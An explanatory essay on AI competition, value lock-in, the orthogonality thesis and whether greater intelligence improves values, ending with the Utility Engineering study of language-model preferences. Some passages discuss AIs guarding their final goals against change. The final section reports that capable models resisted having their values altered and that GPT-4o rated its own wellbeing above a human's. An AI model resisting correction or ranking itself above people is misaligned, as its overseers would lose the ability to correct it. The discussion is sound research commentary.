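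The arithmetic also measures competitive strength on a single scale. Carlsmith notes that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land, so the winner may depend on where the contest takes place. For example, a group that reinvests everything might be bad at keeping allies, which could give an advantage to rivals that reinvest less.

### Whether values and competition come apart

An agent can be good at pursuing power without valuing it for its own sake. Someone who cares only about art can invest everything until the contest is over and then buy paintings, like Christiano's people who buy land before deciding how to use it. If all capable agents behaved like this, they would act identically while they competed, so competition would not favour any of their values over others.

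People are bad at this because they get tired, change their minds and die. A capable AI system need not have these weaknesses. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that if alignment works, an AI system's values will constrain its behaviour much less than people's values constrain theirs.

The argument holds only if the competition ends. If rivals never stop competing, it never becomes safe for the art lover to buy a painting, and an observer could not tell her from a power-maximiser. Her values would survive but have no effect. A treaty that limited growth, or a border she could defend with few resources, would give her a chance to spend, so decoupling works best where something else already restrains the competition.

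A group that wants to preserve particular values also has to trust the AI it builds to compete for it. Each new generation of AI might have slightly different aims, and checking it takes time and computing power. A power-maximiser that is content with any powerful successor can skip the checks. If checking slowed careful groups' growth by 2%, a careless group that started with 1% of the resources would need about 330 doublings to catch up, so the delay may be tolerable. The delay could be much longer when a new design is hard to understand, and in a fast takeoff most designs would be new.

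The careless strategy has some historical support. Britain lost control of its American colonies, but the English language and English law probably spread much further through them than they would have if Britain had founded only colonies it was sure of keeping.

### Whether competition produces cooperation

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, disputes the idea that competition reduces everyone to the same ruthless type. In a December 2025 keynote, he used the example of plankton, which compete fiercely for sunlight in a fairly uniform ocean but remain extremely varied. An organism that spends energy on one ability has less for others, so none can be best at everything. When one type becomes common, other types also gain by specialising against it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

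Human kindness also came from competition. Cooperative groups beat people who fought alone, so evolution favoured feelings that kept such groups together, including affection and anger at cheats. Societies later developed these feelings into ideas such as duty and justice. Millidge therefore thinks many competing AI systems might arrive at similar values for similar reasons. They might cooperate better than people do, because they could share thoughts directly, remember every past betrayal and inspect one another's code.

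Suppose two agents play a game repeatedly. In each round, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they cheat, while an agent that cheats a cooperator gets 5 and leaves its victim with 0. If the victim never cooperates again, the cheat gets 5 once and then 1 in each later round. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as cheating whenever the chance of another round is 50% or more.

This works only if the victim survives and has something to withhold, so rough equality of power is the first of six conditions that Millidge gives for values like ours to evolve. Agents must also be able to gain from trade, remember one another's conduct and communicate well. Cheating must be possible but preventable, and the agents' computing power must be limited. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they cannot work out the consequences of every theft. An AI that could work them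 out might cooperate only when it calculated that cooperating would benefit it.

Millidge accepts that AI systems may fail to meet several of these conditions. For example, an AI could become stronger than all its rivals combined, or AI systems could merge instead of trading. Merging would also remove an old limit on empires. A pharaoh who sent a general to conquer a province had to worry that the general would want the throne, but an AI could send a copy of itself. Millidge thinks the result might be a single enormous mind, though he hopes it would have to adopt widely shared values to persuade others to join.

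Readers of the talk raised two strong objections. One is that people have cooperated mostly with others of similar power, and their treatment of other animals is a discouraging guide to how beings much stronger than us would treat us. The other is that cooperation as a tactic is different from friendship. A company may keep its promises for decades because its reputation is valuable, but few people would care about a world that contained only companies. A reply that appears to be Millidge's own concedes much of this, claiming only that competition *can* produce goodness and accepting that cooperation among AI systems might leave humans out.

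### Accepting that values will change

Robin Hanson thinks the future can be good even if our descendants do not share our values. He argues that competition has shaped life for four billion years, and that most creatures with brains have had lives worth living. Values changed during that time, including those of our own ancestors, and he expects them to keep changing. He imagines descendants who communicate by text so much that most of them lose interest in music, though they enjoy other arts. He does not find this terrible enough to justify desperate measures to prevent it.

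His view allows the changes to become large. Hanson predicts that further competition will eventually produce descendants who value reproduction directly, which is close to what Carlsmith fears. Carlsmith points out that power-maximisers would probably be very intelligent, because they would have to build spaceships and solve new problems. They would also be conscious if any mind that can model itself is conscious.

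Carlsmith is less hopeful about other values. Power-maximisers might cooperate with strong partners, but they would have little reason to be kind to the weak. He compares their world to nature, which some people love and others find horrifying, and thinks there is a serious chance it would be very bad. The four-billion-year record Hanson cites cannot settle this, because until recently no creature could redesign its own mind.

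### The price of limiting competition

Anyone who wants to stop power-maximising values from winning has to prevent people from creating agents with those values, or keep such agents from growing too strong. Carlsmith lists possible restrictions on reproduction, technology, weapons and settlement in space. He compares these restrictions to Cronus eating his children because a prophecy said that one of them would overthrow him.

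Assadi identifies three conditions that could in principle stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong cooperation between several powers, or a defensive advantage so large that each community can ignore its rivals. Someone might put the chance of a world government at 40%, the chance of strong cooperation if there is no world government at 30%, and the chance of a large defensive advantage if there is neither at 30%. The chance that none of the three conditions holds is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 29%. Assadi does not defend particular numbers, and argues only that dismissing the danger requires being very confident about at least one of the conditions.

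The first two conditions need someone with enough power to enforce the rules, and that power is dangerous in the wrong hands. Hanson adds that competition between societies has so far been the only reliable cure for decay within them, and a world government would have no competitors. It might also forbid distant settlements because it could not control them. He would rather test new institutions on a small scale and let the successful ones spread.

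How much of this risk to accept depends on how bad the alternative is. Suppose somebody values good permanent control at 100, bad permanent control at 0, and a future left to competition at 30. That person should favour control only if the chance of getting the good kind is above 30%. Somebody who shares Hanson's outlook might value the competitive future at 70, and so would want that chance to be above 70%. Carlsmith thinks the best futures require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least on power-maximisers, but he finds the means of restraint frightening.

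### How long control could last

Most past rulers who wanted to control the long-term future failed. Hitler promised a thousand-year Reich, but it lasted 12 years. Foreign armies, new technology, rebellion and the deaths of leaders have all brought regimes down. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI able to do all human work, even without superintelligence, could remove these causes of collapse. They think a dominant institution could then pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

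Such an institution would first need to store its values accurately. It could keep an AI mind that understood its founders' wishes and consult it about new cases, whereas nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. Copies would protect this mind from damage. If each of three copies had an independent 1% chance of recording a particular fact wrongly, the chance that most of them were wrong would be about 0.03%, and with five copies it would be about 0.001%.

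The harder task is to prevent an AI's aims from changing as it learns. The institution could restart the original version for each difficult decision, and give several copies the same evidence in different orders to see whether they agreed. It could also have systems that had learned less supervise those that had learned more. If an argument still changed their values, a conservative enough institution could forbid anyone to pursue it, or even halt philosophy and technology altogether.

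Finally, the institution would have to stop its opponents. Renting computing power roughly comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, having an AI watch one person around the clock would have cost nearly $90,000 a year, far more than most people earn. If the price fell a hundredfold, it would cost less than $900. Loyal AI soldiers and officials would also remove the danger of a coup. Preventing coups may matter more than extending the ruler's life, because an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing.

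*AGI and Lock-in* claims only that this is feasible, and says little about whether anyone would do it. The argument assumes that the AGI's builders solve alignment and already dominate the world. It is most convincing for a society that stays on Earth and accepts stagnation. A society that survives for trillions of years would have to leave the solar system and might meet aliens more powerful than itself.

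Will MacAskill thinks some kinds of lasting influence are fairly likely. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the present uncertainty over how good the long-run future will be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He also notes that a future dictatorship might need very little surveillance if its rulers could design the minds of new citizens so that they sincerely approved of the regime.

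Values could also become fixed without a dictator. Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* points out that competition might fix them if the world stopped changing and the fittest values became the most common. According to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a strong defensive advantage in space could instead let each group keep its first claims forever. A reader of that essay asks whether natural selection would continue among immortal institutions with conflicting values. It probably would if they could conquer one another or race for new territory.

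More limited control might avoid some of these dangers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest an institution that resists every source of change except those its members endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Countries could also sign a treaty that banned power-maximising agents and little else, and use AI systems they had designed together to enforce it. Forethought thinks such treaties would be possible in principle if each side could verify what the other's military AI was built to obey. But the enforcers would have to be stronger than any power-maximiser, and anyone who found a way to change their instructions could turn them against everyone else.

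## Whether greater intelligence leads to better values

Power-maximisers would be less worrying if every sufficiently intelligent being came to care about the right things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known pessimists about AI, recalls in *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008) that in the 1990s he thought superintelligence would "necessarily imply supermorality". Intelligence seemed to him to have a great deal to do with being good, because he had used his own to work out his ethics and nobody can explain the prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee.

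### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

In 1997 he turned this hunch into an argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If life has no meaning, every outcome is equally valuable, so people can ignore that possibility when they decide what to do. If life has a meaning, philosophers have failed to agree on it for 2,500 years, so people should build a superintelligence to find it. By this argument, anyone who objected that the machine might wipe out humanity was claiming either that wiping out humanity was right or that nothing was right, and in the second case they had no grounds for complaint.

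The first step works as arithmetic. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nothing matters, and a 10% chance that building the machine is worth 50 and not building it is worth 20. Building then has an expected value of 5 and not building has an expected value of 2. Building would still have the higher expected value if the chance that nothing matters were 99%.

The mistake comes later, in Yudkowsky's unnoticed assumption that any mind that worked out what it should do would be bound to do it. If that is false, the machine might wipe out humanity even though this would be wrong, because it would not care about right and wrong.

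He gave up the belief a few years later, while writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced events towards a certain outcome without any thought. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he explains that he compared this effect with natural selection and human intelligence, and saw that all three push the future into a narrow range of possibilities. An AI could do so with a model of which actions lead to which outcomes and a utility function, which is a rule for scoring the outcomes. With a different rule, the same AI would steer towards different outcomes. He realised that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

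A reader objected that human minds do not work like this, and that nobody had shown that self-modifying minds end up doing so either. Yudkowsky agreed about humans. Rohin Shah has a similar doubt about separating an AI's problem-solving from its goals. Yudkowsky's picture is good evidence that a brilliant mind with terrible goals is possible, but it does not show how likely developers are to build one.

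### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) gave the standard statement of this idea in *The Superintelligent Will*. He claims that a possible mind could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an aim. A mind can apply that skill to any aim, including counting the grains of sand on Boracay. It would need to understand tides and robots to do the counting, but none of this knowledge would give it a reason to adopt a different goal.

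Bostrom allows a few exceptions to his thesis that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A very simple mind could not hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to become less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

Yudkowsky defends the thesis in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) with an argument he takes from David Hume. He argues that if a mind prefers one thing to another, we can trace where that preference entered the system and describe a slightly different mind with the preference reversed. So if one mind considers paperclips a foolish thing to pursue, a slightly different mind is possible that does not.

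The thesis concerns which minds are possible, so it could be true even if every superintelligence that anyone builds is kind. Bostrom says that designers might succeed in giving an AI the goals they want, and that an AI copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives. He also thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. This looks less obvious now because language models learn a great deal about human values from what people write, although a system can describe those values accurately without sharing them.

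Some versions of the thesis claim more than others. Yudkowsky once challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which parts of the case for worrying about AI he denied. Yudkowsky's statement of the thesis included the claim that "moral internalism is false". Internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong must have some motivation to avoid it. Caplan (2016) agreed that AI systems are not "automatically nice", found the other claims too full of jargon to judge, and assumed that they all meant roughly the same thing. But these claims differ, because an internalist can accept that an AI is not automatically nice and still think it would become nicer if it learned some ethics.

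### If there are moral truths to discover

Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational being would act morally. If he was right, and if greater intelligence makes a mind more rational, an intelligence explosion should improve values. For this to happen, there must be moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. More intelligent minds must tend to discover these truths, and the discovery must motivate them strongly enough to outweigh their other aims.

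Philosophers disagree about whether moral truths exist, and no experiment could easily settle the question. Moral realists, who think they do, often find it hard to believe that a machine could master physics and fail to notice that suffering is bad. Bostrom answers with Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit calls this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at predicting events and making plans. A superintelligence might likewise lack whatever ability people use to recognise moral truths. Training could make this more likely, since wrong moral judgements may be harder to detect with tests than wrong predictions in physics.

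People also tend to assume that a superintelligence would discover what they already believe. In *The Singularity*, a reply to commentators on his earlier article, the philosopher David Chalmers notes that Murray Shanahan's imagined superintelligences hold the Buddhist and Wittgensteinian views that Shanahan likes. Chalmers jokes that, by the same reasoning, they will certainly be dualists, as he is. He thinks they would more likely have philosophical insights nobody has anticipated. If that is true of ethics, the moral truth might strike us as bizarre or even horrible.

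Even a machine that discovered moral truths might not act on them. Hume thought that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire, so on his view a machine could know murder is wrong and be indifferent. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Even if moral beliefs motivate by themselves, a stronger desire could outweigh them, much as someone convinced that eating meat is wrong may go on eating it. A very intelligent mind might also never form moral beliefs, or might be so alien that it has nothing like beliefs and desires.

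An AI could even have a reason to avoid moral philosophy. If it wants paperclips and expects that studying ethics would make it stop wanting them, it would expect fewer paperclips as a result. Bostrom expects most agents to protect their final goals for this reason. One of his exceptions is an agent that already wants to become, for example, more compassionate. Whether thinking improves an AI's values may therefore depend on whether it already wanted to improve them.

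If Kant's view did apply to machines, they would be harder to control. A superintelligence might refuse to serve a dictator, but it might also overrule the voters in a democracy. An aligned AI would do neither, so any improvement in values would have to come from its controllers.

### Whether people with better advice would agree

A superintelligent adviser could correct its owner's factual mistakes, point out contradictions and work through more moral arguments than any philosopher has time to read. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill consider how much this would help. A surprising number of people who read their drafts thought that, with such help, even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and doing it.

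Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree. They accept that most people today want health, wealth and freedom, but these things are useful for almost any purpose. Agreement may end once everyone has plenty of them and people turn to what they want for its own sake. Someone who values pleasure might design a life of undifferentiated bliss, which someone who values satisfying desires might find empty because it contains so few desires. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move much further apart as they do more, just as two people walking in opposite directions get further apart the longer they walk.

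The abolition of slavery and the spread of women's rights are uncertain evidence that values improve as people learn more. We judge the past by the values that history happened to give us, so its path will tend to look like progress. Much of the improvement also happened because mistreated groups protested and went on strike. Animals cannot do this, and farmers and slaughterhouses now kill more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year. Developers could also design digital minds that never complained.

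People may also not want the advice. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. You might suspect that you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger after countless years of reflection, but probably still buy the present.

Wealth might make people more generous even if advice did not, because many selfish desires can be fully satisfied. However, billionaires give relatively little. Together they own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return. Some may be planning to give much more later. Some selfish desires, such as a wish to collect galaxies, also have no limit.

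Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that agreement is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, morality probably demands things that most people would find strange. People who expected moral beliefs to change their behaviour might avoid learning the truth, as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. If moral beliefs do not motivate people, everyone could learn the truth and ignore it.

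If there are no such truths, people who start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who want as much happiness as possible might disagree about which experiences are happiest and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

These disagreements matter more if only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill believe the range is narrow, so two people who agree on nearly everything could still each think the other's ideal world wastes most of its potential. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, and now puts it at 5–10%. Someone who thinks many different futures would be nearly as good as the best could accept most of their argument and still be far more optimistic.

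Yudkowsky has long argued that if a powerful AI's goals differ even slightly from ours, the future it creates may contain almost nothing we value. In "An Even Deeper Atheism" (2024), Joe Carlsmith points out that the same reasoning applies to people. Two people's values also differ slightly, and if each had the time to reflect and the power to remake a galaxy, each might find the other's galaxy nearly worthless. Human values could then diverge from one another about as far as an AI's values diverge from ours.

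The argument is strongest for people who would pursue one idea of the good as far as possible. Most people also care somewhat about letting others live as they wish. Someone with unlimited power and a little of that tolerance would leave room for everyone else, whereas a paperclip maximiser would not. But a person might lose that tolerance through reflection, and some ideologies lack it.

### How trade could help people who disagree

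People who never agree can still trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a collector of Roman coins, who can buy most of the coins he wants with a small fraction of the world's money because he cares about them much more than their owners do. In their main example, most people want a pleasant and fairly familiar world, and a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible. The two groups could agree that the majority gets the Milky Way and the minority gets every other galaxy within reach.

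To see how much each side could gain, suppose there are 1,000 galaxies. One group, the homesteaders, values control of the Milky Way at 90 points and control of all the others together at 10. Partial control of either earns a proportional share of the points. The other group, the expanders, cares only about how many galaxies it controls. Without trade, each group gets a share of every galaxy in proportion to its power.

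| Expanders' share of power | Arrangement | Homesteaders' score | Expanders' galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No trade | 50 | 500 |
| 50% | Homesteaders take the Milky Way, expanders the rest | 90 | 999 |
| 1% | No trade | 99 | 10 |
| 1% | Homesteaders take the Milky Way and 95% of the rest | 99.5 | 50 |

With equal power, both sides get almost twice as much of what they want. A group of expanders with 1% of the power can multiply its holdings by five, but still falls far short of 999 galaxies. This is because it has only 1% of the Milky Way to offer, and the homesteaders care a little about distant galaxies. If the homesteaders didn't care about those galaxies at all, the expanders could get all 999 in exchange for that 1%.

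Trade helps much less when two groups both want every galaxy for different purposes, because any galaxy one group gains is lost to the other. Trade is also difficult when one group objects to what the other does in its own territory. A 2026 discussion, *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, considers people who want the future to remain recognisably human and people who hope for successors radically different from us. The first group might see nothing it values in a galaxy of alien successors. That would not prevent a deal, since a distant galaxy without value does the group no harm. But if the group thought those successors were suffering, dividing the territory would not be enough.

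Moorhouse and MacAskill think threats could also wipe out the gains from trade, or leave the world worse off than if nobody had bargained.

Concentrated power is a simpler problem, because a ruler who controls everything has no need to trade. People with good values must also have something to trade with. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would reach the right moral view and act on it. If ten people chosen at random controlled the future, there would be about a 1% chance that the group included at least one such person. If 10,000 people shared control, the chance would be over 99.9%, and that minority could then bargain for much of what it wanted. Real rulers are not a random sample, and may be less likely than most people to want moral advice. Anyone who expects good values to be rare therefore has a strong reason to keep power widely shared during a takeoff.

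### What tests of AI systems have found

If intelligence led minds towards moral truth, more capable AI systems might come to hold similar values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that more capable systems do hold similar values, at least judging by their answers to questions.

They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 18 open-source and five proprietary language models and asked which event the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They also asked each question with the two options swapped, to cancel out any tendency to choose the first one.

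From the answers they estimated a utility for each event, with an average μ (mu) and a spread σ (sigma). The chance that a model prefers event *x* to event *y* is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ (phi) converts the gap between the two averages, measured against their combined spread, into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap equal to the combined spread gives 84%. If this formula predicts a model's other choices well, its preferences are coherent.

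"Utility Engineering", by Mazeika and colleagues, found that utilities estimated from language models' choices between pairs of options predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a holiday, a holiday to a bicycle and a bicycle to a parrot. Choosing by coin toss would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. The estimated utilities therefore predict something beyond the forced choices, but these answers don't show that the models would act the same way.

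The models' preferences also grew more alike as their scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. But some of the preferences the study found don't look like moral insight. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were less inclined to seek power by force, which is reassuring. They were also more opposed to having their values changed, though a mind still looking for the moral truth should presumably welcome some changes.

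There are good reasons to doubt the more startling numbers. A single answer could not show that a model valued all lives equally, and even a slight lean one way across many questions would count as a preference. The method for calculating exchange rates can magnify that lean. It assumes that the value of saving *N* lives is *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, where *a* measures how much the model responds to numbers. If two countries have the same *a* and their values of *b* differ by *d*, the exchange rate is e^(d/a). With a *d* of 2.3 and an *a* of 1, ten lives in one country equal one in the other. Halving *a* would make it 100 to one. An extreme exchange rate may therefore partly reflect how poorly a model takes numbers into account. GPT-4o may also deny, when asked directly, that it prefers one country's people to another's, and it is unclear whether that denial or the exchange rate better predicts what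 it would do.

The growing similarity is probably a more reliable finding, because it does not depend on these exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that it comes from training on overlapping data. Companies also train their models to be polite and harmless in similar ways, and some train them on the outputs of other companies' models. The values of the 23 models are therefore far from independent. If several laboratories trained models only on books published before 1700, the more capable models might converge more closely on the view that slavery was acceptable, because they would have learned the contents of those books more accurately.

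Agreement between models would be much more impressive if they were trained on the writings of separate cultures and all reached a moral view missing from their training data. Shared sources could not explain that agreement as easily, though it still would not prove the view correct.

Another experiment in the study suggests that developers can change a model's values without waiting for it to become wiser. Mazeika and colleagues used American census data to simulate a citizens' assembly, then trained a model to match the assembly's preferences. The model's political bias fell, even on questions it had not been trained on. They chose a representative assembly because they thought it was a fair source of values, but a company or government could presumably use the same method to train a model on its own preferences.
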